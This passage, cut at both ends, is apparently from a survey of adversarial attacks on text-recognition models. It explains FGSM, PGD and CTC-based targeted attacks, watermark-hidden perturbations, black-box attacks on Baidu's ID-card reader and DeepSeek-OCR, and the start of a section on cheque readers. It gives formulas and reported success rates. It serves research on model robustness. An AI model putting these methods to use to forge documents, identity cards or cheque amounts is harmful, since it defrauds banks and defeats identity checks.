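Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² is its variance (a measure of contrast), and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is high when light and dark areas fall in the same places. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. SSIM usually matches human judgement better than PSNR because it compares local patterns, but, like PSNR, it does not account for which strokes distinguish one character from another.

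Both measures can also mislead when people expect the change. Han and colleagues' altered pages have a PSNR of only 22 to 23 decibels, lower than that of the faint grain in the example above, but much of the difference comes from the watermark, which would not look odd on a confidential document.

Checking whether people can still read the altered images can change the success rate considerably. Jiamsuchon and colleagues showed their altered plates to an unstated number of participants from their university and asked whether every character was legible and what the number was. Their method guarantees that Tesseract returns the chosen wrong plate, so the 30% of single-target attacks that failed all failed the human test. Without that test, the reported success rate would have been 100%. Han and colleagues had 15 volunteers judge whether altered pages were readable, which is a weaker test than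 having them read the text out, because people can misread text they judge to be readable.

An attack that leaves a plate legible can also attract attention. The rim doesn't cover the plate, so a person can read the number as easily as before, but Kalidasu and Ganapathy concede that the pattern looks very unnatural. A police officer could read the number correctly and still wonder why the plate has a strange pattern around it.

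## How does a faint change to the pixels produce a different word?

An attacker who has the model's weights can make it read a different word by making thousands of tiny changes to the image, if they all shift the model's scores in the same direction. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a recogniser reads a digit as a 3, and its score for 3 is 4 points higher than its score for 8, a lead called the margin. The word image has 3,200 pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The gradient gives the rate at which the margin changes as each pixel gets lighter. Ignoring sign, this rate averages 0.2 across the pixels. The attacker may change each pixel by 2 steps out of 255, or about 0.008.

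Changing one pixel by that much moves the margin by about 0.0016, which makes no difference. But the attacker can darken every pixel where darkening lowers the margin and lighten all the others, so that the effects add up:

3,200 × 0.2 × 2/255 ≈ 5

The margin drops from 4 to about −1, and the model reads an 8.

Random noise of the same strength would typically move the margin by only about 0.09, because each pixel would become lighter or darker by chance and most of the effects would cancel. A recogniser can therefore cope well with grainy photographs and still fail on much fainter noise that an attacker has computed.

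This sum assumes that each pixel's effect stays the same while the other pixels change. That is roughly true for very small changes and less true for larger ones, so most attacks recompute the gradient many times.

### From gradients to an attack

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step. Beerens and Higham, who tested it on TrOCR in *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, give an untargeted and a targeted version. The untargeted one is

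x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), t))

As before, x is the image, f the text reader, t the correct text, L the loss and ε the budget. The symbol ∇ₓ L stands for the list of gradients, one per pixel. The sign function keeps only their direction, so every pixel moves by the full budget, whichever way raises the loss for the correct text. For a targeted attack, the attacker wants the loss for the chosen wrong text t′ to fall, so the plus becomes a minus:

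x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), t′))

An iterated attack takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. It starts from x₀ = x and repeats

xᵢ₊₁ = clip( xᵢ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xᵢ), t′)) )

If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, the clip operation returns it to the limit. Clipping also keeps every pixel between black and white. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the best-known version, and it usually starts from a random point within ε of the original image. Some attacks on text readers add momentum, so each step follows a running total of past gradients instead of only the latest one. This steadies the search and helps it get out of places where it would otherwise be stuck. Chen and Xu (2020) allow up to 1,000 such steps in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*.

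FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the most effective change within it. A minimum-distortion attack instead fixes the wrong text and looks for the smallest change that produces it:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ over x′, subject to f(x′) = t′ and 0 ≤ x′ ≤ 1

The condition f(x′) = t′ is either met or not, so it has no useful gradient. Song and Shmatikov replace it with a penalty that falls gradually as the output approaches the target:

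minimise c · L_CTC(f(x′), t′) + ‖x′ − x‖₂²

Here L_CTC is the CTC loss for the wrong text, and the second term is the squared L2 distance between the two images. The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the image barely changes and the attack fails. If it is too large, the attack succeeds but leaves more visible noise than necessary. To keep the pixels valid, Song and Shmatikov compute each one from an unrestricted number with the tanh function, whose output stays within fixed limits.

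### Aiming at a whole string

All of these formulas also work for image classifiers. What changes for a text reader is the loss, which has to cover a whole string. With a CTC reader, the collapsing rule determines which slices of the image matter. Take a reader with only three slices, which it labels 3, blank and 8:

| Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | blank | 8 | 38 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 38 |
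| 3 | blank | 3 | 33 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Changing slice 2 to a 3 leaves the output unchanged, because the two 3s merge. Changing slice 3 to a 3 gives 33, because the blank keeps the two digits apart. Making both changes gives a single 3, so an attacker who wanted 33 would lose a digit by also changing the blank.

The attacker doesn't have to work this out by hand, because the CTC loss already accounts for the rule. With three slices, the only label sequence that collapses to 33 is 3, blank, 3. Suppose the model gives these labels probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.04. The loss for 33 is the sum of their negative logarithms, which is 0.05 + 0.11 + 3.22, or about 3.4. Nearly all of it comes from slice 3, so lowering the loss mostly means changing the pixels that affect that slice. The other two terms increase if a change makes the first 3 or the blank less likely.

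For an attention decoder, the loss is a sum over characters:

L = − Σₖ log p(t′ₖ | x, t′₁, …, t′ₖ₋₁)

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability of one target character, given the image and the target characters before it. The attacker therefore computes each step as if the model had already output the earlier target characters correctly. But when the model reads the altered image, it uses its own previous output instead. If it gets the second character wrong, it predicts the third from a different context than the attacker planned for.

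Each letter this decoder outputs depends on the ones before it, whereas a CTC reader's labels don't depend on earlier output. An attacker can therefore cause an error more easily than with a CTC reader, but has more trouble causing a particular one. To turn "horse" into "house", the attacker has to change the third letter and also make sure the decoder still outputs "s" and "e" after it.

### The first attacks on text readers

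In an attack published in 2018, Song and Shmatikov loaded Tesseract's public weights into their own copy of its network and computed the perturbations there. They then tested the altered images on Tesseract itself, so the test included its scaling and beam search, which many later studies of cropped words leave out.

The test used 120 pairs of English words with opposite meanings and similar spellings, such as hire and fire, or ascend and descend, drawn in 16 fonts. The attack took 1,000 gradient steps per image. Tesseract returned the exact opposite for 79% to 97% of the words, depending on the font, and for at least 90% in 14 of the 16 fonts. These were favourable targets because the two words in each pair differed by at most two to four edits, depending on their length.

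The attack also worked within whole documents. In a statement about NATO forces, taken from Hillary Clinton's published emails, Tesseract read "increase" as "decrease" in two places. In another email, it read the date of a dinner as Thursday 21 May instead of Tuesday 19 May, and the length of a visit as 50 minutes instead of 5. The day and the date had to change together, because a mismatch could have given the alteration away. Words from the list of opposites appeared in 2,207 of the 7,945 emails, but the opposite doesn't always fit the sentence, as in Song and Shmatikov's example of "fired the barn" becoming "hired the barn".

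Fluent output matters less if only another program reads it. Song and Shmatikov showed this by attacking sentiment analysis, in which a classifier decides whether a film review is positive or negative. For each word in a review, their algorithm looked for the replacement within two edits that moved the classifier's score furthest in the wrong direction. It made the most influential replacements first and stopped once the classifier was wrong. They then altered the image of the review so that Tesseract would output the new text. In one positive review, "a whole lot of fun" became "a whole lot of junk", and the positive score fell from 0.91 to 0.07.

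Song and Shmatikov tested the image attack on reviews that the classifier originally got right and for which they had already found an altered text that fooled it. On 250 images of such reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, the classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 5%, and on 250 from IMDB it fell to zero. These results show that the image attack reliably delivers a prepared text, but not that every review is vulnerable. Replacing 1% to 2% of the words in IMDB's longer reviews was enough to make the classifier confidently wrong. Rotten Tomatoes reviews required replacing about 30%, which a person reading the output would notice.

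The attack mostly failed outside Tesseract's own network. The altered images did not fool the older version of Tesseract, which cuts lines into single characters. They also did not fool OCRopus, another OCR system with a recurrent network, because it turns every pixel fully black or fully white before reading, which removes almost all of the perturbation.

Printed text was also harder to attack. Song and Shmatikov got Tesseract to read a printed and scanned "Superiority" as "inferiority", but they had to make a change about five times as large as in their digital examples. Tesseract usually rejected images with changes that large as too noisy. Size alone does not determine whether an image gets through, because Tesseract also rejected an altered picture of "implicitly" whose change was smaller than the average for any of the 16 fonts.

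### Finding the balance faster

Yuan and colleagues, also in 2018, worked on the constant that balances the two terms. They put it in front of the distance instead of the loss and called it λ, so a high λ favours small changes. An attacker normally has to try several values for each image. Yuan and colleagues let the optimisation adjust the balance while it alters the image, by minimising

‖x − x′‖₂² / λ₁² + L_CTC(f(x′), t′) / λ₂² + log λ₁² + T log λ₂² + 1/λ₂²

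Each of the first two terms now has its own scale, λ₁ or λ₂, and T is the number of slices. Without the logarithms, the optimisation could shrink both terms towards zero by making the scales very large. The formula comes from treating the attack as two prediction tasks, each with its own level of uncertainty.

They tested it on a CRNN, with a common word of the same length as the target for each image. The results for the IC13 word images show the trade-off:

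| Method | Success | Average L2 distance | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ fixed at 0.1 | 99.9% | 3.57 | 1,622 |
| λ fixed at 1 | 88.6% | 1.75 | 527 |
| λ fixed at 10 | 53.4% | 0.44 | 180 |
| Search over three values of λ | 100% | 1.64 | 1,532 |
| Search over ten values of λ | 100% | 1.58 | 2,139 |
| Adaptive balance | 100% | 2.15 | 480 |

The distances and steps cover only successful attacks, so the small distance for λ = 10 comes from the images that were easiest to attack. The adaptive method was about three times as fast as the three-value search on IC13 and SVT, and six times as fast on IIIT5K, but its changes were larger, by 8% on SVT and by about a third on the other two sets. It is therefore better suited to producing many altered images, for instance to train a more robust model, than to forging a single page when the computer can run longer.

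Yuan and colleagues also tracked the attack on strings of handwritten digits, such as 24500. They inserted, replaced or deleted one digit at a time and examined 100 altered images for each kind of edit. The noise appeared first on the edges of the digits near the intended change. The slice labels usually reached their new pattern within 100 steps, and only those near the edit changed. The remaining steps reduced the noise. Partway through, the noise looked like the target digit, but by the end it had become a sketch that a person couldn't recognise.

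### Recognisers with attention

These early studies attacked only CTC readers. In *What Machines See Is Not What They Get*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020) extended the attack to attention decoders. They took three CTC models (CRNN, Rosetta and STAR-Net) and two attention models (RARE and TRBA) with published weights, and tested them on seven sets of real word images and two of computer-generated ones. On clean images, TRBA was the most accurate of the five models for most of the sets.

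The targeted attack succeeded on more than 99% of the images for every model and set. It usually took 15 to 50 steps, far fewer than Yuan and colleagues needed, but its targets were easier because they differed from the true text by only one or two characters. Yuan and colleagues used entirely different words as targets.

The average L2 distance was between about 1 and 1.6, on a scale where pixels run from −1 to 1. On an image of 3,200 pixels, a distance of 1.2 spread evenly is less than 3 steps out of 255 per pixel, which is close to the budget in the invented example at the start of this section.

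Xu and colleagues describe the targets in their main results as two edits away from the correct text. On IC15, however, these results nearly match those they report separately for one edit. The attack on CRNN needed an average of 13.6 steps in the main results, compared with 14.1 for one edit and 26.1 for two in the separate comparison. The main results therefore probably describe one-character changes. The number of edits hardly affects the success rate, which also stayed above 99% with two.

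Attention gave little protection. TRBA needed about three times as many steps as CRNN for one edit on IC15, but the final changes were almost the same size. RARE, the other attention model, needed no more steps than CRNN, so TRBA's extra steps are probably due more to its deeper feature network than to its decoder.

The untargeted attack usually took fewer than ten steps and succeeded on over 99% of images in most tests. On one of the computer-generated sets, it succeeded against CRNN only 92% of the time, while the targeted attack reached 100%. An untargeted attack can't be harder than a targeted one, since any image that produces a chosen wrong text also meets the untargeted goal. The gap must come from how the untargeted search worked, so it isn't evidence that CRNN resists such attacks.

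Xu and colleagues also confirmed that a perturbation made for one model is much weaker against another. Across pairs of their five models, the success rate ranged from 6% to 33%. Images made with CRNN, the simplest of the five, transferred best on average. The commercial service Baidu OCR misread between 21% and 27% of 800 altered images, for example reading "wrappers" as "wrapper". Some of those errors would probably have happened anyway, because Xu and colleagues give no error rate for Baidu OCR on the unaltered images and note that its character set may differ from that of their models.

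### Hiding the change in a watermark

The texture of walls and shadows hides faint noise in a street photograph, but on a white page the noise looks like grey dirt. Chen and Xu therefore confined the noise to the shape of a watermark, which readers of official documents are used to ignoring. Their method multiplies each gradient step by a mask that is 1 inside the watermark and 0 outside it, so the rest of the page doesn't change.

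The attacks targeted one character in each of 158 Chinese sentences and could change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale, or 51 steps out of 255, which is enough to turn a white background visibly grey. Noise over the whole image produced the chosen text in 92.4% of cases, noise along the edges of the characters, which resembles a printing defect, in 87.3%, and noise inside a watermark in 60.8%. The watermark always sat in the middle of the line, so it often missed the target character.

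The altered Chinese lines also affected Tesseract, which the attack had not used. With noise over the whole image, Tesseract misread 84% of the lines and returned the chosen wrong text for about one in five of all the lines. This doesn't contradict Song and Shmatikov, whose perturbations were much fainter. Chen and Xu suggest that Tesseract may be unable to handle the noise, and even a plain watermark made it misread 17% of the lines.

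*FAWA*, a follow-up by Chen, Sun and Xu, also from 2020, solved the problem of where to place the watermark. Its method, the Fast Adversarial Watermark Attack, first runs an ordinary attack on the page and finds the largest area that the attack alters. It then puts a grey watermark over that area and computes new noise inside it. An optional last step converts the grey to a colour that the OCR system will turn back into the same grey, which makes the black text easier for people to read.

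Chen and colleagues attacked Calamari, an open-source OCR system with a CTC decoder, on computer-generated images of words, sentences and paragraphs in five fonts. Calamari read all the clean images correctly. FAWA and the ordinary attack both produced the chosen wrong text every time. To change a single letter, FAWA needed on average 60% less perturbation and 78% fewer steps than the ordinary attack. To replace a whole word, it needed 56% less perturbation and 50% fewer steps.

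The 60% reduction does not include the watermark itself. The watermark's grey is 81 steps darker than white, so even if it covered only 5% of an image, it would add about 330 to the mean squared error. The reported errors for single-letter changes with a watermark are all below 45, so they must measure only the noise added to a page that already had a watermark. Anyone comparing that page with a clean copy would see a much larger difference. The reduction is still useful to an attacker if the reader expects a watermark and has no clean copy.

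The watermark also helps the attack because black text stands out less against grey than against white, which leaves the noise less contrast to overcome. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the plain watermark without any noise reduced Calamari's accuracy to 7% in Courier, 53% in Helvetica and between 72% and 77% in the other three fonts. An attacker who will accept any error could therefore use a plain grey watermark. The optimised noise is needed to produce a chosen text or to keep a watermark from causing errors. When Chen and colleagues set the correct text as the target, Calamari's accuracy returned to 100%. In 2026, Han and colleagues optimised watermarks against vision-language models.

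In *Generative Adversarial Examples for Sequential Text Recognition Models with Artistic Text Style* (2022), Liu, Cao and Zhang hid the change in decorative lettering. They trained a network to draw text in an ornamental texture. Training rewarded the network when the recogniser returned the chosen wrong text, and when a second network could not tell its lettering from an ordinary rendering in the same style. It also penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Once trained, the network can alter a new word in a single pass, without optimising each image separately.

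Liu and colleagues used six-digit numbers and six-letter words, and attacked the same five types of model as Xu and colleagues. In one example, the network applies a fixed cipher to the digits, so the recogniser reads 146535 as 521393. Their best reported success rate was 100%. They had trained the recognisers on ordinary text in the same ornamental styles, to an accuracy of at least 99.8%, so unfamiliar lettering does not explain the failures. The method could suit a poster or a logo, but ornamental letters would look odd on a payment form.

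### Transformer readers

Beerens and Higham attacked the smallest version of TrOCR, which outputs text as word pieces (tokens). They used images from IAM, a collection of handwritten English lines. In their best-known example, a scanned line reads "A robot may not injure a human being", but after a change too faint to see, TrOCR outputs "A robot may now injure a human being". They altered the file after scanning, so the change never had to survive on paper.

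For this attack, they adapted a loss that Carlini and Wagner had designed for image classifiers. At each position in the output, it measures how far the score of the target token lies below that of the strongest rival:

Σₖ max( 0, highest rival score at k − target score at k )

Once the target token at a position has the highest score, that position adds nothing to the loss, so the search works only on positions that are still wrong. FGSM instead uses the training loss, which keeps falling as a target token's score rises, even when that score is already the highest.

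In the main targeted test, Beerens and Higham tried to replace one randomly chosen token in each line with the model's tenth most likely choice for that position, without changing the rest of the line. The adapted attack succeeded on 25.7% of the lines and single-step FGSM on 8.5%.

That is far below the near-100% rates for CTC and attention models, but the tests differed too much to show that transformers are four times as safe. The search stopped after at most 50 steps, while Song and Shmatikov used 1,000. The tenth most likely token may be out of place in that position, whereas "now" is an ordinary English word that looks much like "not". Beerens and Higham also chose the smallest version partly because earlier research suggested that smaller models resist attacks better, so the larger versions may be easier to fool.

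Untargeted attacks did much more damage, with changes that were still invisible. The average character error rate rose above 1, meaning that correcting the output would take more edits than there are characters in the true line. This can happen because the decoder can add text. In one line about "the Thetans", a very small change turned "Thetans" into "Rhetau" and "are" into "one". A larger change, still almost invisible, produced words that were unrelated to the image but made some sense together. The largest change, which was visible, made TrOCR output part of the alphabet and then repeat "k /" many times. A CTC reader can't keep adding text like this because it has a fixed number of slices to label.

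The successful targeted changes were so small that saving the image could weaken them. On a mostly white line of text, they average less than one brightness level out of 255 per pixel, and an ordinary image file rounds each pixel to a whole level. An attacker would have to account for this rounding when searching for a change, or use a slightly larger change.

### Which edits are easy and which are hard

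Chen and colleagues compared different edits under the same conditions. The table gives the average mean squared error that their ordinary gradient attack needed without a watermark. A higher number means a more visible change. All the examples are edits of the word "parts".

| Edit | Example | Courier | Times | Arial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a letter | pars | 3.2 | 17.2 | 19.2 |
| Insert a letter | partis | 11.6 | 20.3 | 24.3 |
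| Replace a letter with a similar one | pants | 10.5 | 26.4 | 29.8 |
| Replace a letter with a random one | pacts | 14.0 | 31.5 | 36.7 |
| Replace a letter with a dissimilar one | pasts | 17.0 | 35.8 | 42.5 |

Here, "similar" means similar according to the model, because Chen and colleagues ranked the letters by Calamari's scores. A letter that scores close to the correct one needs only a small change in score to overtake it, as in the calculation with the 3 and the 8.

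Deleting a letter is easy with a CTC reader because a blurred letter tends to become a blank, and the reader drops blanks from its output. The attacker only has to stop the reader from recognizing the letter, not make it recognize a different one. But this advantage depends partly on the attack method. With a minimum-distortion attack on a plain background, deletion required slightly larger changes than insertion in three of the five fonts, although it took only about half as many steps.

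Repeating a character is probably among the harder insertions for a CTC reader, because the two copies need a blank between them. With three slices, six label sequences collapse to 3 but only one collapses to 33. Yuan and colleagues did turn 24500 into 245500, but they don't compare the difficulty of this insertion with that of others.

Making more edits to a word requires a larger change to the pixels. When Xu and colleagues went from one edit to two on IC15, the L2 distance rose by 22% to 30%, depending on the model, and the number of steps rose by 39% to about 100%. Chen and colleagues needed a mean squared error of 134 to turn one word in Arial into an unrelated word of the same length, about three times as much as for the hardest single letter.

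The position of the noise also matters. A reader with recurrent layers uses the neighbouring slices to interpret each letter, so an attacker can sometimes change how a letter is read without altering the letter itself, though this is much less effective. When Chen and colleagues moved the watermark about 10 pixels to the right of the target letter, the success rate fell from 100% to between 36% and 45% in four fonts and to 83% in Courier, and the attack needed about 18 times as much perturbation.

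Fonts matter too, but the studies disagree about which is easiest to attack. Chen and colleagues found it was Courier, and attribute this to its thin strokes, which leave less for an attack to overcome. Song and Shmatikov had their lowest success rate on regular Courier, at 79%, and reached 97% on the bold version. Thin type therefore isn't reliably easier to attack, though the two studies used different recognisers and targets.

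To fool a transformer reader, an attacker probably has to choose a word that fits the sentence and looks like the original, such as "now" in place of "not". On a number plate, the easiest edit, deleting a character, may also be the least useful, because the shorter string can fail a simple format check. Replacing a 3 with an 8 keeps the length right and is only slightly harder.

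## Can an attack succeed when only the model's output can be seen?

An attack can sometimes succeed when only the output is visible, but an attacker without the model's weights usually has to make larger changes, submit many trial images or accept an error they can't choose. They can't compute the target model's gradients, so they depend on the output they can see. This may be a confidence score for each possible answer, a single label, only the text or nothing.

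### When the attacker sees nothing

An attacker who sees no output can compute the perturbation on a substitute, a different model whose weights they have, and hope that it also fools the target model. Faint changes like Song and Shmatikov's often don't fool the target, although some of Chen and Xu's stronger watermark noise did.

Xu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Research on Black-box Attack Algorithm by Targeting ID Card Text Recognition*, tried a black-box attack on Baidu's commercial reader for Chinese identity cards. They generated fictitious cards to avoid using real personal data, and trained two CTC readers on about 298,000 images of names, addresses, dates and card numbers. They then ran an untargeted, iterated gradient attack on one of them. To make the noise depend less on that model, they averaged the gradients over slightly different copies of the image and smoothed the result.

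| Budget (steps out of 255) | Substitute | Other local CTC reader | Baidu, names | Baidu, card numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95% | 5% | not tested | not tested |
| 16 | 99% | 40% | not tested | not tested |
| 32 | 100% | 89% | not tested | not tested |
| 48 | 100% | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| 64 | 100% | 100% | 12% | 9% |
| 80 | 100% | 100% | 45% | 44% |
| 96 | not tested | not tested | 84% | 80% |
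| 128 | not tested | not tested | 100% | 100% |

With a budget of 8, the noise almost always fooled the substitute but almost never fooled the other local reader, even though both were trained on the same images. Baidu's reader, which differs from the substitute in ways the attacker can't know, withstood far stronger noise. The 1% and 2% at a budget of 48 also show that Baidu's reader rarely misread these cards for reasons unrelated to the attack. The 2020 test of Baidu OCR did not include this check.

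A budget of 128 is half the range from black to white, so the noise is obvious. Xu, Feng and colleagues used a mask to keep the noise off the characters, which left them readable. The mask lowered the average success rate on Baidu by only 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

The 100% includes fields that Baidu failed to return. In one example, Baidu returned a wrong name and failed to detect the card number. An identity check that receives no number would probably reject the card. The attack therefore suits an impostor less well than it suits someone who wants to keep their details from software, which is the use Xu, Feng and colleagues have in mind.

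The noise still worked after the cards were printed. Xu, Feng and colleagues printed ten of the cards made with a budget of 128 and photographed them with a phone at various distances and in various light. Baidu got the name and number wrong in all 90 photographs but read the other fields correctly, so printing and photography alone don't explain the errors. While computing the noise, the researchers had randomly resized the image, changed its brightness and added grain so that the noise would still work when photographed. They credit this step for the result, but they didn't print any cards made without it.

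Two more local readers, one with an attention decoder and one based on a transformer, misread between 59% and 75% of the images at a budget of 8, depending on the attack method. These models may be easier to fool by transfer, but Xu, Feng and colleagues report accuracy on clean images only for the two CTC readers, so the models may have misread some of these images even without the attack.

*Skeletonization-Based Adversarial Perturbations* (January 2026) also relies on transfer to reach a commercial model. Its attack on pictures of mathematical formulas thins the writing to its skeleton to narrow the search for useful changes, then sends the altered pictures to ChatGPT.

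### When the model returns confidence scores

If the model returns scores, an attacker can tell whether a trial change helped even when the text stays the same. For example, if the score for the correct reading falls from 0.95 to 0.93, the change helped.

The obvious way to estimate a gradient, changing one pixel value at a time, takes far too many queries. A page of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels in three colours has about 3.1 million values, so raising and lowering each one would take about 6.3 million queries per gradient.

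Gradient estimation nudges all the values at once. The attacker draws a random direction u, which is a list with one random number for each value in the image. They submit one copy of the image with a small multiple of u added and another with the same multiple subtracted. If the loss is lower for the first copy, the image should move along u, and if it is lower for the second, the image should move the opposite way. The attacker repeats this for q directions and averages the results:

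ĝ = (1/q) · Σᵢ [ ( L(x′ + h·uᵢ) − L(x′ − h·uᵢ) ) / 2h ] · uᵢ

Here L(x′) is the loss computed from the reader's output for the image x′, h is the size of the nudge, and ĝ is the estimated gradient. The attacker then uses ĝ in place of the true gradient in an iterated attack.

Each estimate takes 2q queries whatever the size of the image, but it is less accurate for larger images. With four random directions in a space of 3.1 million dimensions, the estimate is typically almost at right angles to the true gradient (the cosine of the angle is about √(4/3,100,000), or 0.001). An attack on a whole page therefore needs a great many rounds or some way to narrow the search.

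Published query counts come mostly from attacks on image classifiers and vary widely. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) estimates only the sign of each gradient entry. It allows 10,000 queries per attempt but needed an average of 12 on a standard model for MNIST's handwritten digits. The attack in *EvoBA* (2021), which could change at most 100 of a digit's 784 pixels, averaged 193 queries on the 56% of digits that took the fewest.

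Bayram and Barner (2022) point out in *A Black-Box Attack on Optical Character Recognition Systems* that many OCR systems turn the image black and white before reading it. This removes most small changes to pixel values, so the attacker has to choose which pixels to flip. Bayram and Barner designed an attack for such images and tested it on three classifier networks, which give each image a single label. Balkanski and colleagues' attack on cheque readers also works on black-and-white images and relies on confidence scores.

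*Less Is Better* (2021) and *The Best Protection is Attack* (2023) apply black-box search to scene text, changing only a few pixels. The later attack uses differential evolution, which combines candidate changes into new ones and keeps those that work best. According to Xu, Feng and colleagues, it needs the probability of each character and fooled Baidu's scene-text service about 40% of the time. Their own attack succeeded 100% of the time, but it was tested on a different Baidu service and added noise to the whole background, so the two rates aren't comparable.

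### When it returns only a label or a text

If a classifier returns only a label, an attacker can start from an image that already gets the wrong label and move it gradually towards the original, querying the model to check that the label stays wrong. *Hard Label Based Small Query Black Box Adversarial Attack* (2024) describes this setting as harder than one where the model returns scores. It adds that query-based attacks generally succeed more often than transfer attacks but need many queries.

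Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use fewer queries. According to *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025), gradient estimation uses many queries to sample around the current image rather than to update it. The paper's method uses the edges in the target image to make faster progress early on. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2019) guided their guesses with gradients from a substitute model, and also attacked a Google Cloud service. Their work concerned image classification, not text.

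Sun and colleagues consider a text string even weaker feedback than a label, because a string has no obvious boundary between right and wrong. This is debatable, since an attacker can create a boundary by checking whether the output contains the text they want, and the string also shows which characters have changed. *Towards Irreversible Attack* likewise describes the output of text recognisers as rich in information.

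When an attacker sees only the output text, the main difficulty is that the text changes in discrete steps. Suppose a plate reader returns 23FC6A. If a small change to the image in one direction gives 28FC6A and the opposite change still gives 23FC6A, the attacker knows which direction to follow. If both give 23FC6A, the attacker has used two queries and learned almost nothing, although the model's underlying scores may have changed.

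### The test on DeepSeek-OCR

In August 2026, Sun and colleagues attacked DeepSeek-OCR by estimating gradients from its output text alone. They present this as the first attack of its kind on a generative OCR model. *Ask, Attend, Attack* (2024) had already used only the output of image-to-text models to try to make them produce chosen texts, so the new part is applying the idea to OCR.

To turn two strings a and b into a number, Sun and colleagues use a similarity ratio:

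ρ(a, b) = 2M / (|a| + |b|)

M is the total length of the matching runs of characters, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the strings. Identical strings score 1. For 23FC6A and 28FC6A, five characters match, so ρ is 10/12, or 0.83. An untargeted attack tries to make the output less similar to the clean reading, while a targeted attack tries to make it more similar to the chosen text.

Each round uses four random directions, which takes eight queries. The attack then updates the image with Adam, an optimiser that sets the step for each pixel from running averages of past gradients, and clips the result to a budget of 8/255. One more query checks the result. With 20 rounds and one query for the clean page, the most a page can cost is

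1 + (2 × 4 + 1) × 20 = 181 queries

The test also imitates an online service by saving every image as a JPEG before DeepSeek-OCR reads it.

The attack failed on all nine English pages that Sun and colleagues had completed. They had decided in advance to count an attack as successful only if the similarity was 0.05 or less and the output still contained some text. The completed targeted runs, on Chinese pages, didn't change the output at all.

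Nine pages are too few to rule out a moderately effective attack. An attack that works on one page in five would still fail on nine in a row about 13% of the time. The threshold for success is also much stricter than a fraudster needs. An invoice with every amount wrong but the rest intact could score above 0.9 and would count as a failed attack.

The most dramatic result came from one of DeepSeek-OCR's official demonstration pages, which Sun and colleagues exclude from the count. The altered page looked much like the original, but the output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters. DeepSeek-OCR repeated a sentence about children in a classroom with more and more punctuation, then output parts of its prompt. Similarity fell to 0.057, which would still have narrowly missed the threshold. Much of the fall comes from the added length, because an output that long could score at most 0.44 even if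 it contained the whole clean text.

On another demonstration page, a targeted run cut the output from 4,182 characters to 1,151 without producing the target phrase. This loss gives targeted attacks very little guidance. If the attacker wants to change one digit on a page of 1,000 characters, the clean output already has a similarity of 0.999 to the target. Most misreadings elsewhere on the page make the score worse, and few perturbations will produce the right digit.

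It isn't clear that the search caused the repetition loop. With the settings that Sun and colleagues report, Adam's first step can move almost every pixel by about 0.03, nearly the whole budget, in a direction estimated from only four samples. After one round, the change to the page may therefore be close to random noise at full strength. They planned to compare the attack with random noise, blur and JPEG compression alone, and to read each clean page ten times to measure how much the output varies by itself, but had not finished these controls.

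Sun and colleagues claim that the procedure works from start to finish with only text as feedback, and that it exposed severe failures. They don't claim that it can produce a chosen text, succeed at any general rate or work on other models. The full evaluation they promise does not appear to have come out by early October 2026. They chose DeepSeek-OCR because its public weights let others repeat the test. With those weights, a real attacker could use gradients instead of text feedback, but Sun and colleagues did not test how well that would work.

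### Rounding, compression and rate limits

Saving an image rounds away any change smaller than half a step. The smallest change that Sun and colleagues considered was about a ten-thousandth of a step. At that size, the two copies of an unaltered page used to estimate the gradient would be identical once saved, so the estimate would be zero.

JPEG compression causes a similar problem. It divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It usually rounds fine patterns most heavily, and random noise contains many of them. A larger nudge is more likely to survive but gives a cruder estimate of the gradient. The largest nudge on Sun and colleagues' list, typically about 4 steps, uses half of the 8-step budget. On white paper, half of each nudge to the background is also lost because the pixels can't become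 any lighter.

Compression can also push a pixel beyond the attacker's limit on how much it may change, so Sun and colleagues enforce the limit before saving the JPEG and measure the visible difference afterwards. Querying the real service has an advantage over computing gradients on a bare model, because the attacker sees the effect of each change after rounding and compression. A change that alters the text has therefore already survived both.

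With a rate limit of ten pages a minute, attacking a single page would take about 18 minutes with 181 queries, but nearly 17 hours with 10,000. A long run of almost identical pages from one account would also be easy to notice. Transfer avoids most of these problems because the attacker develops the attack on their own computer. Even so, Xu, Feng and colleagues limited their Baidu test to names and card numbers, partly to control the cost of the calls.

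## Can a cheque reader be made to accept a wrong amount?

Balkanski and colleagues showed in 2020 that altered cheque images can make a commercial reader return a wrong amount. They altered 111 images and tested them on software from companies that supply major US banks. For 19 of the images (17.1%), the software returned the same wrong amount for the figures and the words. They altered only image files, not paper cheques. This appears to be the only public test of such an attack on the software that banks use to read amounts.

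### Why faint noise fails on a cheque

US banks exchange cheque images in pure black and white, with no greys. The Federal Reserve accepts only such images, at 200 to 240 dots per inch, according to BankersOnline, a website for bank staff. ANSI's *TIFF Image Format for Image Exchange* (2014), a US standard for exchanging cheque images, also covers only black-and-white images. Cheque-reading software also converts images to black and white, a step called binarisation, before it reads the amount.

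The simplest way to binarise an image is to set a threshold. In their tests on handwritten characters, Balkanski and colleagues turned every pixel value below 128 into 0 and every other value into 1. If an attacker darkens a patch of white paper from 250 to 242, the patch still comes out white and the reader receives the same image as before. Changes this small can only switch pixels that were already close to 128, which are mostly on the blurred edges of strokes. Attacks that combine thousands of tiny changes therefore lose nearly all their effect.

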